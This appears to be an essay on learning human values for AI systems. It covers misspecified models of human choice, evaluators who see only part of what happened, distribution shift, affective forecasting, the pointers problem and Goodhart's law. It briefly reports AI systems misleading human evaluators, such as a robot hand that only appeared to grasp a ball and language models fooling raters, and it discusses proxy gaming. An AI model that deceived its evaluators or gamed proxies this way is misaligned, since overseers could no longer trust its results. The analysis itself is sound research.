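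Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help show what they value. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. Anyone who could read the procedure she followed could tell which motive she had, but this would mean finding out which patterns in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. It would be easier to watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, although interpreting her behavior also relies on normative assumptions.

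### How much a wrong model of the chooser matters

No developer will have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage than irrationality itself. When the learner had a correct model of the person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes even helped. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and took a small nearby reward because a larger one was out of sight. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the nearby reward was not much worse than the larger one.

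Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when the assumed model of human behaviour is only slightly wrong. In their setup, the learner fits the unknown parameters of a reward function to the observed choices. They used KL divergence to measure the gap between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour.

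For any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of observed choices, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose inferred parameters are badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter in the same range represents whether she prefers low or high numbers. Her true parameter is close to 0, so she prefers low numbers, but she hugely overvalues a tiny range of numbers around 1. Because the range is so narrow, her behaviour hardly differs from the model overall. But if the only choice in the data is the number 1, the learner infers a parameter close to 1. This error requires her bias to affect exactly the choices the learner observed but not similar ones, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

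Their reassuring result is that, under certain assumptions, the error shrinks as the model of the person improves:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

One assumption is that the data determine a single reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. The other, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made someone less likely to take an action, raising it further cannot make them more likely to take it. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption, because going up is the best move when the parameter is low or high but not in between.

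They also ran experiments in small grid mazes and the video game Lunar Lander, simulating people with false beliefs about how their moves would turn out. In the mazes, they also simulated people who cared too little about later rewards. Larger departures from the assumed model led to larger errors in the inferred reward, but small departures did not lead to very large errors. They then collected games of Lunar Lander from ten real people and tried to infer each landing pad's location from how the player flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the pad's inferred location shrank as the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model.

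This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the right answer. A developer trying to improve a model of human choice doesn't know the right answer.

A small gap can also make the inferred sign wrong. The 60% example satisfies both assumptions, as long as the scores are limited to some range. If the woman is polite, the true advantage of company is -0.39, and a model without bias predicts that she will accept 40% of visits, but she accepts 60%. The KL divergence between these is only about 0.08 nats, but the inferred advantage is off by 0.8 and has the wrong sign. Under the formula, a better model of her would lower the limit on the error, but a fairly good model is not guaranteed to get the sign right.

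Skalse and Abate prove that a learner which assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best actions, even if that assumption is wrong, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The reluctant woman meets this condition, since company is better for her and she accepts it more often than not, but the polite woman does not.

The guarantee covers only the best actions. The assistant would still estimate the value of company to the reluctant woman at 0.41 instead of 1.21. If a visit meant missing a radio concert worth 1 point to her, the assistant would wrongly cancel the visit. To rank all policies correctly, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about β, because an error in β just rescales the scores. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee even for the best actions if that assumption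 is wrong in any way.

Mistakes about how people weigh the future are harder to tolerate. Researchers usually assume that people multiply the value of a reward by a discount factor for each step they have to wait. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.9. It could then add a term to the woman's reward function that gives her 90,000 points when a visitor arrives and takes away 100,000 when the visitor leaves one step later. With a factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 90,000 at the time of arrival, so the two cancel and the term has no effect on predicted choices. But if her real factor is 0.901, the loss is worth 90,100, and the term penalizes each visit by 100 points. Because the term can be arbitrarily large, a tiny mistake about the factor can lead to an enormous mistake about the value of visits.

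Skalse and Abate's first paper showed that a learner with any mistaken assumption about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, is not guaranteed to find exactly the right best actions. They presumed that small mistakes would lead to similar actions, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed mathematically that they need not. Its measure of distance between reward functions is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the mistake, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true reward functions, and Skalse and Abate consider 0.5 very large.

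Skalse and Abate proved something similar for small differences in behaviour. If the woman accepts 50.1% of visits, she slightly prefers company, and if she accepts 49.9%, she slightly prefers to be alone. Her behaviour is almost the same in both cases, but her preferences are opposite, so the distance is 1. However, the measure ignores how strongly she cares, and if she is almost indifferent, getting her preference backwards does her almost no harm. They acknowledge that their measure is strict and that others might allow weaker guarantees.

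They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters, because this treats scores of 0.01 and -0.01 as almost the same even though they lead to opposite actions. They add that in most real cases the data fit more than one reward function, and the strange term in the discounting example is one reason why.

Hong and colleagues give only a very loose limit on the harm from a wrong discount factor. It limits the KL divergence, which in turn limits the error in the parameters. In their mazes, with five actions and a largest reward of 3, mistaking a factor of 0.98 for 0.97 gives a limit of 500 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. The errors in their simulations were much smaller, which is better evidence. Skalse and Abate get their worst cases because the learner considers every possible reward function. They suggest that restricting it to plausible ones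 might rule out the worst errors, as long as the true reward function is still included.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

People who have definite values and express them honestly can also mislead the learner if they are wrong about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Language models have since misled human evaluators who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers.

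Lang and Forré propose interpreting an evaluator's feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. If a developer knows that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they want it to grasp the ball. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues (2024) treated a belief as a set of probabilities over possible sequences of events, and showed in toy examples that modelling such beliefs can help. Lang and Forré consider this account of belief unrealistic and instead assume that people think in terms of features. They also assume that an evaluator's rating is the sum, over all features, of how much of the feature the evaluator believes was present multiplied by how much they value it.

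For example, suppose the woman's daughter is away and rates her mother's afternoons from short messages, and take the daughter's wishes as the target values. The features are hours of company and hours outdoors. From one message, the daughter believes her mother had two hours of company indoors, and she gives that afternoon 4 points. From another, she believes her mother spent an hour outdoors with a neighbour, and she gives that afternoon 5. In fact, her mother and the neighbour spent that hour indoors because it rained. A system that credited the 5 points to what really happened would conclude that an hour of company indoors is worth 5. A system that knew what the daughter believed would infer that an hour of company is worth 2 and an hour outdoors adds 3.

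This works because her beliefs about company and time outdoors did not always change together. Suppose instead that every message led her to believe that her mother had company only outdoors and went outdoors only with company. She gives one hour of company outdoors 5 points and two hours 10. The ratings now show only that the two values add up to 5 points an hour, so company could be worth 2 and being outdoors 3, or company 5 and being outdoors nothing. Two hours of company indoors would be worth 4 points in the first case and 10 in the second, and more ratings of the same kind would not show which case is true.

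In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed in. If time with the mother really was always spent outdoors, and she never went out alone, every way of dividing the 5 points would give each possible afternoon the same score, so the ambiguity would do no harm. Ambiguity can also shrink if the developer already knows something about the values, such as that two features matter equally.

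All this assumes that the developer knows which features the evaluator uses, how those features relate to what really happens, and what the evaluator believes after each observation. It also assumes that the evaluator can give exact numerical ratings. If the developer knows neither the values nor the beliefs, the problem from the 60% example returns. The daughter's 5 points for the rainy afternoon might mean that she thought they had gone out, or that she knew they had stayed in and values company highly.

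Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a less exact model can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and still leaves no ambiguity. A more flexible model is more likely to include the truth, but also more likely to fit the same ratings in several ways. They suggest building such a model by adapting large pre-trained AI models, whose internal representations may already contain many of the features people use. The proposal is preliminary, and their work so far is theoretical.

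## What changes in unfamiliar situations, for the model and for people

The visits assistant can make the errors described so far, such as mistaking politeness for pleasure, on an ordinary day. But it also has to plan days unlike any in its evidence, and the woman may be a poor guide to these because she has not lived through any like them either.

People care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system has to predict most of their values from a small sample. Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the "value generalization problem" in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

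### Three sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift, the gap between the situations a model was learned from and those it is used in, can arise in three ways. Testing the visits model on held-out choices does not reveal any of them, because those choices came from the same spring as the rest of the evidence.

The world can change by itself. By November it is dark before five, one of the neighbours has moved away, and the woman's hip has started to hurt. Her health never varied in the spring and nobody recorded it, so the model scores a long walk in November exactly as it did in April.

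Even if nothing around her changes, the assistant can leave its evidence behind by searching for better plans. Suppose that in the spring she never had more than an hour of company a day. Some of the 300 candidate plans may fill the whole day with visitors, and if the model scores one of those highest, the assistant will book it. The harder it searches, the further from the spring days it is likely to end up. (This is the setting for the mechanism called extremal Goodhart.)

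The woman can change too, sometimes because of the assistant. After months of full afternoons, she might stop phoning her old friends and come to depend on the visits. Her later choices would then favour more visits, and learning from those choices would reinforce the assistant's policy. New evidence would show what she wants now, but not whether she would have welcomed the change beforehand.

If the situations are new but the woman has not changed, which statisticians call covariate shift, the evidence from the spring is still true, but the assistant needs more evidence about the new situations. If the woman has changed, she values the same day differently than she did in the spring, and the old evidence can mislead. Her choices alone may not show which has happened. If she turns down a walk in November, she may have stopped liking walks, or she may like them as much as ever but not want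 to walk with a sore hip.

### How a small error becomes a large one

A model can be nearly perfect on its evidence and disastrous elsewhere. Suppose that the true value to the woman of h hours of company a day is

4h - h²

Company improves her day, but each extra hour adds less, and after two hours additional company makes the day worse. After more than four hours, she would rather have spent the day alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the assistant observes the value of each day directly as a score, and that its evidence is spread evenly over days with between 0 and 1 hour of company.

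The developer fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest average squared error. Between 0 and 1, the line closest to h² in this sense is h - 1/6. Putting it in place of h² gives

4h - (h - 1/6) = 3h + 1/6

For a day with h hours of company, the line exceeds the true value by h² - h + 1/6. Over the range of the evidence, the average squared error is 1/180, and its square root, the typical error, is about 0.07. Since the true values run from 0 to 3, the line accounts for more than 99% of their variation. A test on other spring days would show almost no error.

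| Hours of company | True value | Model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.67 | -0.08 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.17 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.17 | 12.17 |
| 10 | -60 | 30.17 | 90.17 |

The model does no harm if the assistant uses it only for plans of up to an hour, because the full hour gets the highest score and is also the best plan in that range. But the model's score rises by 3 points with every added hour, so the assistant always recommends the longest day available. If that is ten hours, the model predicts about 30 points and the woman gets -60. The best choice was two hours, worth 4 points, so the regret is 64. Picking a length between 0 and 10 hours at random would have given an average regret of about 17.

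A developer who suspected that the line should bend could add an h² term. The formula would then have the right form, but the evidence would have to show how strongly the curve bends, and real evidence is noisy. If each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the estimated coefficient of h² after n days is about

√(180/n)

The true coefficient is -1. After 100 days the standard error is 1.3, so the assistant cannot tell whether the curve bends down or up. After 1,000 days, a 95% confidence interval would typically run from about -1.8 to -0.2. The best day would have a little over one hour of company if the coefficient were at the lower end of that interval, and more than nine hours if it were at the upper end.

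A wider range of evidence helps far more than a larger amount. The estimate would be 16 times as precise with days spread over 0 to 4 hours as with the same number of days spread over 0 to 1 hour. The assistant would need 256 times as many days to get that precision from the narrower range.

Even unlimited, noise-free evidence from the narrow range would not be enough without an assumption about the shape of the curve. Suppose the true value followed 4h - h² up to one hour and then continued as the straight line 2h + 1. This function fits every spring day perfectly, but it makes ten hours of company worth 21 points. A flexible model could represent either function, and the spring evidence would give no basis for choosing the right one.

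### Asking people to imagine it

The assistant could ask the woman how she would feel about a ten-hour day before booking one. She has never had such a day, so her answer would be a prediction. Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting, and much of their research has found an impact bias, in which people expect events to affect them more strongly and for longer than the events really do. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of consumers who overestimate how much pleasure a new car will bring and might be better off spending the money on something else.

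Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through the break-up of a close romantic relationship predicted, on average, that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. Students who had been through a break-up reported an average of 5.42 if it had happened in the past two months and 5.46 if it was longer ago. Neither group was less happy than the students making the predictions, whose current average was 5.27.

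Some of the forecasts were accurate. The 334 single students predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into a new relationship, close to the 5.91 and 5.71 that students in newer and older relationships reported.

The study compared different people, so it does not show that any individual made a mistake. Students who had never had a break-up may be people who would take one harder. Some of the students who had been through one had presumably ended the relationship themselves, which is less painful. Gilbert and colleagues recognised the second problem, so they turned to an event that almost nobody wants, being denied tenure (a permanent university post).

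The 33 assistant professors who took part predicted that they would average 3.42 over the first five years after being refused tenure. Former colleagues who had been refused within the past five years reported an average of 4.71. For years six to ten, the predicted average was 4.97 and the reported average was 5.23. The assistant professors apparently knew that they would recover but overestimated how long it would take. However, the 4.71 average comes from only seven people, and only about a third of the assistant professors contacted sent back complete answers.

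One cause of the impact bias is focalism. When people imagine an event, they forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert's example is football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win and leave out their deadlines at work. A second cause is immune neglect, from which the 1998 paper takes its title. People rationalise bad events and make the best of them, but they do not foresee doing so. This should lead them to overestimate the effects of bad events but not of good ones, which fits the accurate forecasts about new relationships.

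Misconstrual, a third cause, is the most relevant to unfamiliar situations. Gilbert and colleagues point out that "going blind" could mean losing one's sight slowly to an inherited condition or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. A forecaster imagines one version of an event but may experience another. If the assistant asked the woman about a day full of visitors, she might picture her daughter and both neighbours around the table, when the plan was for a series of people she hardly knew.

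Critics have questioned how large the impact bias is. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the wording of the questions creates part of it. Researchers often ask people how happy they will be in general after an event, and people may take this to mean how they will feel about the event. If so, a student who answered 3.89 may have been predicting, perhaps correctly, how she would feel whenever she thought about the break-up. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that in a meta-analysis and experiments, people predicted the intensity of their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general.

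Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many contrary studies, miscoded some of those they included, and merged conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. Both sides accept that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last, and they disagree mainly about intensity. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the findings inconsistent, since some studies report overestimates, some underestimates, and others accurate forecasts. Whichever side is right, the wording of a question matters for developers. An assistant would misjudge how much a neighbour matters if it treated answers to "How would you feel about your neighbour moving away?" and "How happy would you be after he moved?" as interchangeable.

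These results suggest that a value model and the person it describes could fail in the same situations, leaving the person least able to correct the model where it has no data. This would apply to unfamiliar situations in particular only if people forecast less accurately as situations become stranger. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued for something close to this. In her account, a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, teaches people something they could not have learned any other way and changes what they most want, so they cannot work out its value beforehand by imagining it.

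Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's claim by sorting the studies in an existing meta-analysis. They found four studies on transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 on other experiences, with 4,104. The average forecasting error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the rest. They concluded that people misjudge their future happiness about equally in both cases.

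Four studies are too few to settle the matter. The statistical test also seems to count participants rather than studies. Participants in the same study all faced much the same event, so counting them separately would make the result look more certain than it is. The meta-analysis includes studies with the wording that Levine and colleagues criticised, which could hide a difference between the two groups if it adds a similar error to both. Paul's point about changing preferences would stand even if people could forecast their happiness perfectly, because a person might know that she will be happy after a change and still not want to become someone who is happy that way.

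The best available evidence therefore suggests that people's forecasts are fairly inaccurate in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. It does not show that self-knowledge gets worse in unfamiliar situations, whereas the model's errors clearly grow there. All of this research measures happiness, which may be only part of what someone values. For example, the woman might want her neighbour to take a better job in another town even though she expects, correctly, to miss him.

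An inaccurate forecast can still be useful. Suppose the spring evidence has fixed the straight line but not the bend, and the assistant uses the woman's guess about ten hours of company to estimate the bend. She remembers how pleasant an hour is but forgets how tiring visitors can be, so she guesses that ten hours would be worth 0, the same as a day alone, which is 60 points too high. If the assistant fits a curve to the line in the spring range and her guess at ten hours, the curve peaks at about five hours, which is actually worth -5 to her. The regret falls from 64 to 9. If she had guessed 20, the curve would still be rising at ten hours, and asking her would not have changed the plan.

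### When concepts come apart

The calculation depends on "company" meaning the same thing every day. In the spring, an hour of company always meant that somebody who knew the woman sat with her and talked because they wanted to. Because these parts always occurred together, the model needed only one feature for them. By winter, the assistant could offer a video call with her daughter, a paid carer who works quietly in the next room, or a companion robot. Each has only some of the parts. The spring evidence does not show which parts mattered, and a more precise estimate of the value of company would not show this either.

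AI researchers use the term "model splintering" for what happens when a concept that works in one model of the world breaks down in another. Scientists deal with something similar when they refine a theory. The ideal gas law describes any gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but more exact equations treat nitrogen and oxygen differently, so one description under the old law covers several cases under the new equations. With values, the person also has to decide how much each new case matters.

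In some of these cases, the model fails where people would not. An image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by colour and then call a white cat a dog. Anyone could correct that mistake, so the developer needs to collect more human evidence. The robot case is different because the woman may have no view about whether an hour with a robot counts as company, and collecting more evidence from her might only record a preference she formed while answering.

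Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that the difficulty is more fundamental, because people's values concern latent variables, which are things they infer and never observe directly. The woman wants her neighbour to actually enjoy his visits, not just seem to, but she can observe only his face, his words and how long he stays. So what she values depends on the real state of the world, but she can describe it only in terms of her own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

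In Wentworth's starkest example, a person values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, so an AI system could not satisfy the wish by deceiving the person. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what the person values. A system that adopts the person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, while in a better picture the value has no clear meaning. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find what in the world, if anything, a person's concepts refer to.

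Most concepts match real patterns better than "ghost" does. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise trees, because trees form a repeating pattern and examining one helps predict others. "Company" is probably somewhere between "ghost" and "tree". It refers to a real pattern, but the pattern's edges are unclear, and new technology produces cases near them.

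In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks these worlds as highly as peaceful ones if no picture shows the genocide, but ranks them low if a few pictures show news reports of mass graves. A system that ignores the difference between what people want and what they can see may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Lang and Forré's idea of modelling what evaluators believe would help, but only if the developer could say what the evaluators' concepts refer to.

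Asking people to rank descriptions of the system's actions instead does not avoid the problem. People cannot work out all the consequences of an action, and they have no concept of some actions. Wentworth mentions genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have had no way to represent. The system also cannot always learn what people value from their behaviour. A person may care about the happiness of strangers whose lives they will never affect, so their choices cannot reveal how much they care.

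A commenter on Wentworth's essay replied that people already have experience of losing concepts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts has to decide what to do about the wish to keep them happy, and might honour the memory of the dead instead. An AI system could learn which ways of revising concepts people endorse and follow those. It is reasonable to hope that this would work in cases that resemble earlier revisions, but the system would then depend on another generalisation from limited evidence.

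### Whether there is a fact to be right about

If the woman has no view about robots, and different ways of extending her past choices give different answers, it is not obvious that one answer is correct. The usual statement of Goodhart's law assumes that a correct answer exists, because it describes a gap between a proxy and a target.

Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in *Goodhart*, the last essay of a series on value learning. Humans are physical systems, and nothing in a physical description of a brain is labelled as a value. To infer values, somebody has to choose which physical system counts as the person, how to interpret its behaviour, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to new cases. Different choices lead to different values, and Steiner sees no reason to think that only one set of choices is right. He credits much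 of this view to Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that many explanations fit the same behaviour.

Steiner proposes replacing the usual picture, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, with Relative Goodhart, in which one can compare sets of inferred values only with each other. The usual arguments seemed to show that strong optimisation pushes the world into states where a proxy diverges from the true values. Under Relative Goodhart, they show instead that it pushes the world into states where reasonable models of the same person diverge from each other. Steiner argues that the whole idea of human preferences breaks down in such states, and he does not think they contain a hidden paradise.

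On this view, an AI system misbehaves if it models people in ways they would object to, settles conflicts between models in ways they dislike, or pushes the world into states where the models no longer work. How people want to be modeled is itself a preference the system has to learn, so the standard is partly circular, which Steiner accepts.

He also has to explain why Goodhart's law seems so clear in everyday cases. In one of his examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. We can see that this went wrong without a theory of true values, because any sensible model of the trainers would represent them as wanting a clean pool.

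Steiner introduced competent preferences to make this precise. A person competently prefers one thing to another if treating them as an agent with that preference helps predict their behaviour across a wide range of situations. One rough measure is the number of bits the preference saves in predicting behaviour, minus the number needed to describe it. For example, if the woman accepts 90% of visits, knowing this saves about 53 bits over 100 answers compared with guessing at even odds. If she accepts 60%, it saves only about 3. If describing the preference takes 10 bits, it is worth including in a model of her only in the first case.

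Competence also depends on whether a preference stays the same across contexts. If the woman's answer changed with the wording of the question, the preference would predict little. Two conflicting preferences can both be competent, like the wish to eat bacon and the wish to stay slim. Steiner calls a preference one-sided when no competent preference conflicts with it, as with the trainers and their pool.

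The measure still has the problems of inferring values from choices. The reluctant woman and the polite one accept the same 60% of visits, so both explanations save the same number of bits. Steiner's approach works only if something first restricts the models to those that treat people as agents with ordinary human limits, and he lists how to do this among his unsolved problems. Competence also differs from importance, since someone may care deeply about a matter but choose erratically. And an AI system might produce something so complicated that nobody has a competent preference about it. Steiner concedes that his measure does not easily explain what is wrong in such cases.

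One speculative model of the mind also raises doubts about whether people have definite values. In this model, many subsystems each track some quantity, such as hunger or social status, and act to keep it where they predict it should be. Beliefs and motives are then hard to separate. For example, a person who confidently expects to fail may act in ways that cause failure without wanting it in any ordinary sense. Choices come from bargaining or conflict among the subsystems, and which one dominates can depend on the question. If this is roughly right, extending a person's values beyond the situations their mind can model may be ill-defined, not just difficult. The model still allows for firm preferences where the subsystems agree.

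One objection is that there may be a right answer about what a person values, even if it is hard to infer from behaviour or several methods give different answers. A doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has should not conclude that the patient has neither. Steiner's case is stronger than this objection suggests, because he argues that even complete knowledge of a person's brain would leave several acceptable interpretations of that person's values. But that is a philosophical claim about what values are, and no experiment described so far establishes it.

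Another reply is that the argument about Goodhart effects can assume true values for simplicity. If learning from human evidence goes wrong even when people have perfectly definite values, indefinite values will hardly make the task easier. In the visits calculation, for example, the woman has an exact value function and reliable scores, and the assistant still books a terrible day.

Assuming that people have definite true values works for showing that a particular method can fail, but it is less convincing as a basis for claims about how hard value learning is overall. The assumption also makes the target smaller, because almost every learned model misses a single right answer. If many readings of a person are acceptable, a system needs to match only one of them. Steiner makes this point when he describes the aim as landing "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values". Dropping the assumption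 might therefore remove some of the errors that seemed unavoidable, though not the gross ones.

The gross errors matter most for the five-premise argument, and they do not depend on a single right answer. Suppose there are three reasonable readings of how the woman values h hours of company a day:

| Reading | Best length | Regret at 2 hours | Regret at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h - h² | 1 hour | 1 | 81 |
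| 4h - h² | 2 hours | 0 | 64 |
| 6h - h² | 3 hours | 1 | 49 |

There may be no fact about which reading is correct, and so no fact about whether one, two or three hours would be best. But on every reading, a ten-hour day is terrible and two hours is at worst slightly wrong. Agreement of this kind is enough to conclude that outcomes can be poor.

The word "reasonable" excludes explanations such as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed one, in which the woman always fails to get what she wants. On that explanation, the ten-hour day would be the best of all. Excluding it takes a normative assumption, though one that hardly anyone would dispute. Cases are harder when people who share all the ordinary assumptions still disagree, as they might about the robot.

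Steiner wants AI systems to avoid situations where the readings diverge widely. A commenter on his essay objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. The visits assistant faces this problem by November. With one neighbour gone and the woman's hip sore, none of its plans resembles a spring day, and leaving her alone for the winter would be unfamiliar too.

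## How optimisation selects for the model's errors

Premise 4 is that optimisation favours options the model overrates. The visits assistant books the highest-scoring plan each day. If it picked its November plans at random instead, the model's errors would partly cancel out over the winter.

Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a pattern in economic statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants rearrange the balance sheets to meet the legal definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to the bank's stability.

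### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's remark does not explain why such patterns collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a score is the true value plus noise, the highest-scoring options tend to have both high true values and noise in their favour, so their true values are usually lower than their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic mechanism and think it unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error. In a value model, the noise comes from inconsistent raters and too few comparisons, and it would exist even if people knew themselves perfectly and the distribution never shifted. Limited introspective access adds to it, because raters cannot identify the influences that distorted their judgements. Distribution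 shift adds more, because the model's predictions are least reliable where it has no evidence.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to situations where the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. This happened when a straight line fitted to short visits led to a recommendation of ten hours of company. Manheim and Garrabrant call that case model insufficiency, because one relationship holds throughout and the model is too simple to capture it. In other cases the relationship itself changes. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed accurately may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a more extreme example, in which a system learns to maximise smiles because they accompany happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but filling the world with microscopic smiley faces would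 produce far more. Extremal Goodhart depends on distribution shift but does not require a failure of introspection.

In causal Goodhart, the system acts on something that used to accompany the goal, and its action breaks the link. Suppose again that the woman enjoys a neighbour's visits because he comes before she is tired, but credits his conversation. If the assistant booked him for the evenings, his score would stay high but she would enjoy his visits less. Because of her limited introspection, she could not warn the assistant that the timing mattered. The assistant would cause the distribution shift itself, by moving his visits to a time when she is tired, which never happened in the spring.

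Causal Goodhart can occur even when the optimiser understands the system correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone with an accurate model of local winds could build so many windmills that the winds change. Similarly, visiting the neighbours every day could wear out the goodwill that made them pleasant company.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. If the charity were paid for each visit, its volunteer might notice that warm remarks lead to more bookings and encourage the woman to make them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Limited introspection makes the woman easier to manipulate, since she will not notice everything that affects her judgement. The manipulation also creates a distribution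 shift, because her warm remarks no longer mean what they did in the spring.

### When the optimiser's curse does harm

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest-scoring option tends to select one whose score is too high, even though the noise is random and favours no particular option. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler studied this effect as the optimiser's curse. Suppose the assistant compares 300 equally good plans, and its scores contain normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 2.9 points on average, compared with about 1.5 if there were only ten plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. He expects the problem to get worse as AI systems become more powerful, because they will search more options and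 find larger errors.

However, disappointment does not always mean harm. In this example the plans are equally good, so the woman loses nothing. If some plans are better than others and all the scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring plan is still the best bet. If the system only ranked plans, without predicting how good they would be, it would book the same ones, but there would be no predictions for them to fall short of. Some critics therefore doubt that the optimiser's curse adds anything to the danger of optimising the wrong proxy.

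A short calculation shows when these critics are right. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. A plan with score M then has an expected value of

M/(1 + σ²)

If σ is the same for every plan, this divides all the scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. But if some scores are noisier than others, the order can change:

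| Plan | Score | Noise (σ) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

The assistant would book the unfamiliar plan, although the familiar one would be a point better on average. Value models are likely to have this problem because they have far more evidence about some options than others. Distribution shift can therefore make a harmless curse harmful.

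A search over many options will almost certainly pick one with a noisy score. If half of the assistant's 300 plans were familiar and half unfamiliar, with the same noise as in the table, an unfamiliar plan would nearly always score highest. Its true value would average about 0.8, compared with about 2.4 for the highest-scoring familiar plan.

Even so, 0.8 is better than 0, the average value of a plan picked at random. Optimisation can do worse than random choice in this way only if the noisier options are also worse on average. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the highest estimate would select a losing action about nine times in ten and lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 for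 picking at random. The woman's unfamiliar days may well be worse on average too, since she and her visitors partly chose what her familiar days were like.

The natural remedy is to mark down each score according to how noisy it is, as the formula does. This works if the assistant knows how noisy its scores are. In the table's example, it would still book the wrong plan if it thought the noise in the unfamiliar score was below about 1.7 instead of 3. Yudkowsky warns that a wide search will tend to find the options whose noise the system has underestimated.

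Some errors need no remedy. A model that overrates every plan by five points still ranks them correctly. If the best plan is better than the others by much more than the typical error, noise will rarely change which plan is chosen.

### Rare but enormous errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous. Several researchers have asked what happens when they sometimes are, using a simple model in which the proxy M is the goal G plus an error:

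M = G + error

If the goal G and the error are independent, normal and equally variable, the expected value of G is half the score M. A plan that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and a plan that scores 6 is worth 3. The gap between score and value grows, but the value grows too, so selecting for higher scores keeps helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that in this case the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

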